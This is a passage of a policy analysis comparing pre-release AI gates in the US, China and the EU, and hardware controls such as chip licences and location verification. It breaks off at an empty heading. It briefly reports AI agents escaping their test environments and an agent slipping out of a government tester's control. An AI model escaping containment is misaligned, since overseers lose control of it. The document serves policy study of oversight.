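The Senate bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The choice makes some sense because the department runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories and already has classified computers and scientists cleared to use them. Developers would have to take part and hand over information, including how they designed and trained a model. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these requirements, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki.

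The bill would require developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them. A developer that handed over everything could apparently still release a model that did badly, but one that withheld its training records could not release even a harmless model. *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about chemical security, notes that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers and no new money, but predicts that the duty to provide information, backed by a fine, would grow into active regulation.

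The minimum fine is small for a large company. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. It might pay a few weeks of fines to keep a rival from launching first, though a court could set a higher fine.

The bill deals with open-weight models better than the voluntary framework of August 2026, which apparently leaves them out. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* notes that the bill's definition of "deploy" includes releasing an open-source system. The developer would therefore have to take part in testing before publishing the weights, when the release could still be stopped.

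The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, wtfvote.us listed its latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The idea may outlast it, since a draft bill published by Senator Blackburn's office contains an evaluation programme with the same name.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model, including its own assessment of catastrophic risk, by the day it deployed the model. It would not require a government test before release. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have access to records, staff and systems, and would report to the department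 and the developer at least every six months. Its work would include models in internal use, which most gates do not cover.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. Only the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

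The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. It could request a hearing, at which the department would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it.

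Anthropic had none of these protections in June 2026, but the bill would not have guaranteed that a court would review the evidence for a shutdown. A provisional order would require no technical assessment, and until a final order replaced it, a developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. The whole 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 could have happened under a provisional order. If the Secretary had then lifted the order, no court would have reviewed the evidence.

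These orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to use export controls by giving another reason. Lutnick's June letter, for instance, cited the risk that foreign military intelligence users would obtain the models. A court would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

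An order would bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer defy it, which would presumably include a cloud company that kept selling the model. It would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the banned model's answers. But it probably wouldn't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, argues that it would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. A developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. But the Secretary could stop the model only after concluding that a catastrophe was imminent. A weak safeguard that helped criminals carry out many small attacks would not meet that standard.

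The compute threshold creates another gap, because the department could raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with half the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models. Because the verifier requirement depends on both revenue and spending, a company that had spent $15 billion on development but had few sales would not need a verifier. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against the company if its model was above the compute threshold.

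The Foundation for American Innovation argues that CAISI could supply respected methods without being in charge, leaving licensing and enforcement to other officials. This would keep a small scientific body out of political fights but also let the Secretary override its judgement.

### Prospects in Congress

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. Eleven other members had co-sponsored the bill by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI has asked for federal legislation, but the bill leaves out the CAISI evaluation that is central to OpenAI's blueprint.

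The sponsors may now disagree about state law. The July text would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. In Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Obernolte says that House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill from the summer before 3 January, when the new Congress meets.

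Democrats will control both chambers from January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. President Trump has dismissed the need for AI guardrails, so a bill that lets the government block a release would need either his consent or many Republican votes. Republicans support some of these ideas. For example, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Representative Lieu).

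### Release or refusal by default

A rule about missed deadlines can matter more than the quality of the test. In an invented example, developers release 40 frontier models a year, of which 2 are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, the test stops 1.6 dangerous models a year, lets 0.4 through and delays 3.8 of the 38 safe ones.

Now suppose the agency can test only 24 of the 40, chosen at random. That is roughly CAISI's past pace of two a month.

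| Invented example, yearly averages | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 2.0 | 0 |
| All 40 tested | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 24 tested, the rest released | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 24 tested, the rest refused | 0.2 | 17.5 |

If untested models are released by default, the shortage of testers more than doubles the number of dangerous models released. If they are refused by default, the shortage keeps nearly half the safe models off the market, and the queue grows by 16 models a year. An agency that tested the most worrying models first would do better under either rule.

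The broadest proposed rule for blocking AI systems is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public.

The law could set a deadline for testing, allow one fixed extension, and let the agency block a model that failed. Developers would then know the longest possible wait, and the agency would have time to finish a difficult test. But an extension only helps with an occasional rush. If the agency was always short of testers, every developer would wait for the full extension and some models would still be released untested.

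### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of a compulsory test often point to drug regulation. An American company can't sell a new drug until it proves that the drug is safe and effective and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA aims to decide most standard applications within about ten months to a year, and the drug stays off the market if the agency misses that target.

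A review that long would suit AI poorly. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best models, so a Chinese open-weight model might match an American one before the regulator had decided whether to allow the American model. Developers also keep changing their models, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. The law would have to specify which changes required a new test, as OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint.

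For early trials, by contrast, the FDA lets a company start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans, unless the agency orders it to wait. This is release by default, but the agency can block it, a power that OpenAI's blueprint leaves out. The rule works partly because early trials involve few people and doctors can monitor all of them. An AI law could similarly let a developer supply a few known customers after 30 days and require approval before general sale.

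The FDA's history also shows that regulators have a reason to be too cautious. People harmed by a bad drug can be identified and may appear on television, while those who would have benefited from a delayed one usually never know it. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, since the public would blame it for a disaster but would rarely notice that a useful product arrived three months late.

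### Delay, incumbents and political misuse

Whether a compulsory test is worth the delays it causes depends heavily on what share of models are dangerous. In the invented example, suppose that each wrongly delayed model costs society $100 million. Testing all 40 models then causes delays that cost $380 million a year, so the test pays for itself if each dangerous release it prevents would have done more than about $240 million in damage. That is well below the $1 billion threshold in the FRONTIER Act. If only one model in 400 is dangerous, the break-even figure rises to about $5 billion. Nobody knows the true share, so people who agree about the test's accuracy can still disagree about whether to require it.

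The example also supports a right of appeal. The test flags 5.4 models a year, of which 3.8 are safe, so a developer that objects to a failed test has a fair chance of being right. Suppose the agency retested flagged models and cleared those that passed. If the retest had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, the agency would clear about nine in ten of the wrongly flagged models, but also an additional 0.32 dangerous models a year.

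A compulsory test could also protect established companies from competition. A large developer can afford a compliance department and a month's wait, but a start-up might run out of money. Khan calls the requirement a "tollbooth" that a new company reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier market. The effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays for the test. The FRONTIER Act exempts small companies from the most expensive duties. In its blueprint, OpenAI promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups but gives no threshold.

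After the events of June 2026, political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. Under refusal by default, an official can punish a company by doing nothing, which is difficult to challenge in court, whereas release by default requires the official to issue an order and defend it. The FRONTIER Act adds some protection by requiring notice to Congress within three days and publication of final orders. But the Secretary issues the provisional order, can choose the hearing officer and need only consult the under secretary for AI security, whom the Secretary also appoints. An independent commission with fixed terms would be harder to misuse but slower to act in an emergency.

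Publishing the test results would make it harder for officials to favour a company, because outsiders could see which developers had failed and still gone to market.

### Industry bodies, private auditors and the White House Accord

Some proposals would have a body outside the government do the testing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours an industry standards body. An example in finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund. It can suspend or expel a firm, and it is effective because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it. If membership of an AI body were voluntary, a developer could resign as soon as it got a bad result, and the body could no longer stop the release. The developer's rivals would also help set the standards and might gain from a delay.

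California and Illinois have turned to private auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, leaves developers to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. California has since considered bills to create a framework for independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI supports both.

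Neither state appears to let an auditor hold back a model. OpenAI proposes annual audits under federal law, in which an auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. A company with lax rules could therefore pass easily. Khan adds that the developer would choose and pay the auditor. She thinks that, with only about five frontier developers in the country, government assessors could start sooner and be more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

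The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have somewhat more freedom to criticise. They would judge whether the safeguards were adequate, not just whether the company had followed its own rules. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits. Even so, a verifier that wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the Commerce Secretary.

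The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 gives outsiders even less power. Reuters reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December to set dates. Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two main model platforms besides Google's, were not among them.

Besides hiring an external auditor by 31 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to announce how they would keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by 31 January 2027, when the minimum internal standards are also due. The auditor can monitor a model, but it works under contract to the company, and the committee is part of the company. A company could launch a model over its auditor's objection without breaking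 any law.

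## Legal gates in China and the European Union

In China, many AI products need the government's acceptance before the public can use them, which is more than any of the leading American proposals would require. The European Union lets developers release a model without prior approval. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to examine a model and demand that its developer take it off the market.

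### Which Chinese services must register

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and several other agencies issued interim rules on generative AI in July 2023. The rules took effect that August, according to China Daily. Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service has "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization". This category is broad, since almost any public chatbot could influence opinion.

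A company that offers a service built on its own model must apply through the CAC's local office and complete a filing with the national body. If an app only calls a model that someone has already filed, the local office can register the app itself, which is easier. Apps that use an unfiled model can't take this route, so a developer that hasn't filed its model loses the Chinese businesses that might have built on it, as well as its own Chinese users.

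By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services in China had completed a national filing and local offices had registered 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings by the end of 2025. The pace of national filings has risen from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. These totals do not count models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

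### Question banks and pass marks

The current test comes from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or spreading pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

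The company builds three banks of questions, draws a sample from each and checks the model's answers.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that check for risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
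| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A model can give risky answers to 100 of 1,000 sampled questions and still pass the first test. It can pass the second test after answering up to 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused. Because that test uses only 300 questions, a model that refuses 93% of such questions on average has about a one in ten chance of reaching the required 95%.

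The third bank detects models that pass the second test by refusing nearly everything. It must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by training its model to avoid politics. The model has to discuss these subjects without producing content that would fail the first test.

The standard also bars companies from using a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Companies must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for detecting such material. They must update the list weekly and the question banks monthly.

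The company does much of this work itself. It writes the questions, and the standard suggests that it use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. A high score may partly show that the developer trained the model to pass its own test. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, which all offer AI services, also helped draft the standard. CSET's editors think it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

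### Review, updates and takedowns

Officials and outside testers can use the same standard to check a company's work. A reviewer following it would read the safety records, inspect new samples of the training data and put questions to the service. The reviewer would manually check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and expect at least 96% to be clean. The standard does not specify how often officials must repeat the company's tests.

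It is also unclear how long a filing takes. The CAC's notices give the number of completed filings but not waiting times or the number of failed applications. The wait matters because a service stays off the market until its filing is complete. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, whereas CAISI in Washington has averaged about two evaluations a month. The CAC can move faster partly because companies do much of the testing, and because marking answers to fixed questions takes less skill than finding out whether a model can break into a network.

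Once a service is live, its provider must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The standard requires companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. In September and October the CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing. This suggests that companies don't submit most updates to the regulator, unless they file new versions as new services.

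The CAC may take down a public service that hasn't filed. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) says this is most likely when the service has many users or produces illegal content. The founder of the AI companion app Alien Chat is being prosecuted over pornographic content the app generated. In the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to a July 2026 newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than ten times the number of services that had filed by the end of August. The figure covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many products lacked a filing, but it suggests that many reach users before officials notice them.

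Chambers reports that app stores must verify compliance before listing a service, but it says this in a passage about AI companions. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains that these services, which imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, have had their own rules since 15 July 2026. It is unclear whether app stores must also check all other generative AI apps, and cloud companies appear to have no equivalent duty.

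Where app stores have this duty, they enforce a government decision, much as Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers do. A store can ask the AI provider for proof that it has met the regulator's requirements, so the store doesn't need to understand the model. The provider could still offer its service through a website, which no app store controls.

### Dangerous abilities, internal use and published weights

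The Chinese test mainly measures the content of a model's answers. None of its 31 risks covers the abilities that CAISI and AISI test for, such as carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish. A question about writing malware might count as a request for illegal content, but the tester would record only whether the answer was acceptable. A model could refuse all 500 questions in the refusal bank and still be very good at hacking once someone had jailbroken it or removed its safeguards.

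The system doesn't cover internal use either, because the 2023 rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer can use a model for months to write code or help train its successor without filing it.

Publishing a model's weights apparently does not count as a public service. Anyone in China who builds a chatbot on the model has to file or register the chatbot, but someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately does not. The standard requires models built into phones and other devices to include a keyword filter and accept security updates, but a user who controls the weights can leave both out.

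These gaps make sense if the system's main purpose is to control information. Carvao describes the Chinese system as "deeply tied to information control", although he sees a similarity with American testing, since both governments want to examine a model before it reaches the public. In a July 2026 report on digital rights, the rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC) says that political requirements are increasingly part of the design of Chinese AI systems. A country can therefore have a working gate that doesn't address the dangers most Western proposals focus on.

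### Sending Chinese models abroad

In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of exports that China bans or restricts. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the restrictions would cover a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model met any one of several conditions. These include 10^26 operations of computing, two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's leading models.

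The draft would also ban exports of certain technologies for AI-assisted cyberattacks and for generating malicious code, and would require a licence for some tools that find software flaws. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the aims were to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The domestic test does not measure misuse or human control.

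The consultation closed on 15 November, and the list still appears to be a draft. But since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there or transferring control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says no earlier revision of the list came with interim registration, and interprets the requirement as a way to collect data before deciding what to license.

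Registration does not seem to have stopped a release so far. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* relays a Chinese state media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered, then published models and licensed them overseas. The ministries also plan automatic licences for open-source technology, under which the government would learn of a release but have little chance to refuse it.

China's draft export controls would not affect foreign customers who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to Shivam in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. In June the US government treated Fable 5's online service as needing an export licence. China's draft instead controls the transfer of the technology, which is closer to traditional export law.

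### Release without approval in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some AI systems, such as those used in medical devices, to go through an assessment before sale. It does not require this for general-purpose models, but their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

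Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A cluster of 30,000 chips that needs 96 days to reach Biden's threshold would pass the European one in under ten. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

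Under Article 55, the developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission is concerned about, including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. These are much closer to what CAISI and AISI test for than the 31 risks in the Chinese standard are.

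The Act leaves the release decision with the developer, who doesn't have to wait for the Commission to review any documents. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have, also promise to write a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market and to give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. If so, it could learn about a problem early, but the developer could still launch during the evaluation.

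An open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk, as Arab48 reported in October 2026. The developer must therefore test the model even if it plans to give the weights away. A recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, so for open-weight models these tests matter more than the Commission's power to order one.

The Act only partly covers internal use. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules apply throughout a model's life cycle. But an explanatory passage at the start of the Act excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could probably rely on this exclusion for a research model it never intended to sell.

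### From a question to a recall

The Commission would normally reach a restriction in stages, which the Act sets out in Articles 91 to 94:

1. It requests documents or other information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can hire outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel can also prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission an alert.
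3. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from sale or recall it from those who already use it.

The AI Office may hold talks with the developer before the later stages. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Otherwise, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible.

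The Act doesn't clearly require every stage. The Commission may demand measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act doesn't repeat this condition for a restriction or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it would let the Commission order a recall without testing the model. A court would probably still want strong evidence, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

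The Commission has to rely on the developer to switch the model off. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million, about 11 days of sales. A fine that large is a much stronger deterrent than the minimum fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

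### What the Commission has used

The Commission began the first stage within a month by sending formal requests for information. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August 2026, but Mätzler, who represents AI companies and saw the process directly, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. In others, the Commission asked more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data to explain how they were complying with copyright rules. Arab48 says all 30 or so replies were about safety and security, but Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that most concerned training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission has not published the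 names, and a request doesn't mean that it has found a violation.

The European Commission's language became stronger in September, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier told developers to "get their house in order", and that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

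The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This needs care, because a government tester can also lose control of an agent, as AISI's accidents in July showed. Until the environments are ready, the Commission will have to depend heavily on outside experts or on what developers tell it.

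In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its August requests. By early December there appeared to be no public case of it using these powers to restrict a model or fine a developer. The threat of such action may have influenced developers in private, but outsiders cannot yet tell how well the later stages work.

### Speed and secrecy

China requires official approval before a chatbot is released and Europe does not, so slow officials keep harmless chatbots off the market in China and leave dangerous models in use in Europe. A European restriction would normally take at least two weeks because the developer has a right to respond, whereas Anthropic shut down Fable 5 less than five hours after receiving the American order. The Commission would have to use the emergency exception to act that quickly.

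Outsiders can learn more about the Chinese test than about the classified American benchmark, because the pass marks and the list of services that have filed are public. But the CAC doesn't publish test results or say why an application failed. The Commission also keeps company information confidential and hasn't yet named the developers it has questioned. It has published guidance on what developers must do, but not a score at which it would restrict a model.

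### Appeals and political control

A developer could challenge a European restriction before the EU's General Court, and the EU's courts can cancel or reduce a fine. Suing doesn't automatically suspend the restriction, so the developer would have to ask the court for an interim order and might lose weeks of sales while it waited. Even so, the Commission would have to give its reasons and defend them before judges it doesn't control.

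Chinese companies can in principle request a review of an official decision or challenge it in court, but there appears to be no public case of a developer overturning the refusal of a filing. A company that will need the same office's acceptance for its next product has a strong reason to change the model quietly and apply again.

The CAC is not independent of politics, because it is also the office of a Communist Party commission. Its website carries both names. The first group of risks in the standard includes harming "the national image", so an official can cite the published criteria to reject a truthful but unwelcome answer. If officials misused their power, outsiders would find it hard to tell, because protecting the Party's position is part of the test.

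The Commission is a political body too. It runs the EU's trade policy and wants Europe to depend less on foreign technology. Help Net Security expects the new powers to add to existing tension with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An American developer facing a recall might suspect protectionism, much as Anthropic's supporters suspected revenge in June. The court and the duty to give reasons would offer some protection against a politically motivated recall. The Commission would also have to answer to 27 national governments, several of which want American developers' investment.

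### Reach over foreign developers

China and the EU both apply their rules to foreign companies that serve their markets. The AI Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before selling a general-purpose model there. China's 2023 rules cover services offered from abroad to the public in China. Apple has gone through China's filing process for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a November report that Apple had extended the filing to tablets and laptops.

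China can also act without the developer's cooperation. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked inside the country. Users can get round the block with software that hides their location, but most businesses can't build a product on a service they reach that way. The Commission has no comparable system for models and depends more on large developers having offices, customers and money in Europe. A small company with none of these could ignore a fine, and a Chinese developer of open-weight models might have little revenue in Europe to protect.

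### Withholding a model from a market

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can choose not to offer a model there. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it wouldn't release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its main concern was European privacy law and the use of personal data for training, not the AI Act. Meta did publish the weights elsewhere. Its licence didn't cover people and companies based in the EU, but they could still obtain a copy.

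Withholding a closed model is more effective because the developer controls the servers and can refuse customers with a European address. The developer can also delay a launch or offer Europeans a weaker version. Regulators may find it hard to tell whether it does so because of safety, the cost of compliance or another government's wishes. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, only approved American organisations could use it, and this probably had more to do with the US government than with the EU. In the same month the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

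The size of the EU market limits how often developers will leave it. A developer earning €2 billion a year in the EU would lose about €77 million in sales from a two-week suspension, but the full €2 billion every year if it left. Leaving over one short review would make little sense. A company with few European customers, or one that expected repeated recalls, might decide differently. Even a large developer might launch in the United States first and bring the model to Europe once the main legal questions were settled.

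Chinese regulators have less to lose than European ones if foreign developers withdraw. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, and domestic companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI supply the market. Europe has fewer strong developers. If American companies withheld their best models, European businesses and cyber defenders would have to use weaker ones.

A model withheld from a country can still be used to harm it. A criminal elsewhere could use a model never sold in the EU to attack a computer network in Germany. The Commission could not recall that model and might not have been able to test it. The Commission's powers work best on developers that want European customers, and the most dangerous model in a given month may be one not yet offered in Europe.

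## Chips that check before they run

A regulator can order a recall only from a company it can reach. But anyone who runs a frontier model needs chips, and a check built into the chip would go wherever the chip went. It could cover small foreign clouds and companies with their own data centres, which customer checks by cloud companies mostly miss.

Two American research organisations published studies of this idea in January 2024. The Center for a New American Security, in *Secure, Governable Chips*, argued that AI chips already contained much of the necessary technology, but engineers would have to strengthen it against owners who wanted to defeat it. RAND, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, studied a chip that needs a licence to keep running, and another that can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of chips. The second design would stop a buyer from combining many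 small purchases into a large training cluster. It would do little to control deployment, because 16 chips are enough to run a finished model.

### Licences for computing

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme of operating licences for chips. Each licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of work, such as a number of operations. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence.

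The researcher James Petrie designed a simple version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). A chip maker could deliver it as an update to the firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Offline licensing, as he calls it, works roughly as follows:

1. The operator asks a regulator for a licence for a particular chip.
2. The regulator writes a short message that names the chip and the amount of computing, and signs it with a secret key.
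3. The operator loads the message onto the chip, from a memory stick if necessary, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.
4. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence is meant for it, and confirms that nobody has used the licence before.
5. The chip counts down as it works and stops at zero.

Petrie thinks existing chips could support licence checks within a year if they have three fairly common security features. Firmware verification makes the chip reject any firmware that its maker hasn't signed. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older version without the licence check. Secure non-volatile memory keeps a record when the power is off, so the owner can't reuse a licence by restarting the chip.

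The size of a licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilisation uses up a licence for 10^21 operations in about 29 days. If a regulator stopped issuing licences to a developer, its chips would keep working for about two weeks on average. Smaller licences would make a refusal take effect sooner, but they would also make every operator more dependent on the regulator's office. A week-long failure at that office would stop about a quarter of all chips if licences lasted 29 days and renewal dates were evenly spread, and nearly all of them if licences lasted one day. Operators could store spare licences in case of such a failure, but a developer could then use its spares to keep running its chips after a refusal.

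A licence controls who can compute and how much, but not which model runs. A chip could use the same 10^21 operations to forecast the weather or to run a model that a regulator had rejected. To keep one model out of use, the regulator would have to refuse licences to everyone who might run it, which would also stop their other work. A wrong refusal that idled 30,000 chips would cost a cloud company about $2.2 million a day, at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, and its customers would lose whatever they were running.

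Licensed hardware has a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock. But no AI chip on sale appears to need a government's permission to keep working.

### Timing a signal to find a chip

A chip can also help prove where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains a method that uses "landmark servers", computers at known locations. A server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes.

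Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. In general, the maximum distance is the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time. Cables take indirect routes and the chip needs time to sign its reply, so the true distance is usually much shorter.

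Suppose the operator of a data centre in Kuala Lumpur says its chips are still there. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur over fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China, even if the owner used a radio link, which carries signals at about 300 km per millisecond and extends the limit to 1,500 km. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, and can't prepare an answer in advance because the server's request contains a random number. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because a busy network can also delay replies from nearby chips. The method therefore needs servers fairly close to where the chips are supposed to be.

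Researchers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer. The checks were developed to deal with smuggling. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that shell companies in countries such as Malaysia import chips legally, relabel them and send them to China, sometimes 10,000 at a time. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few staff to trace such shipments.

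A location check would act as a gate only if combined with geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. Inside that area, the chip would run any model its owner loaded. A regulator could use geofencing to confine powerful chips to data centres that inspectors visit, but the inspectors would still have to find out which models were running there.

### Attestation

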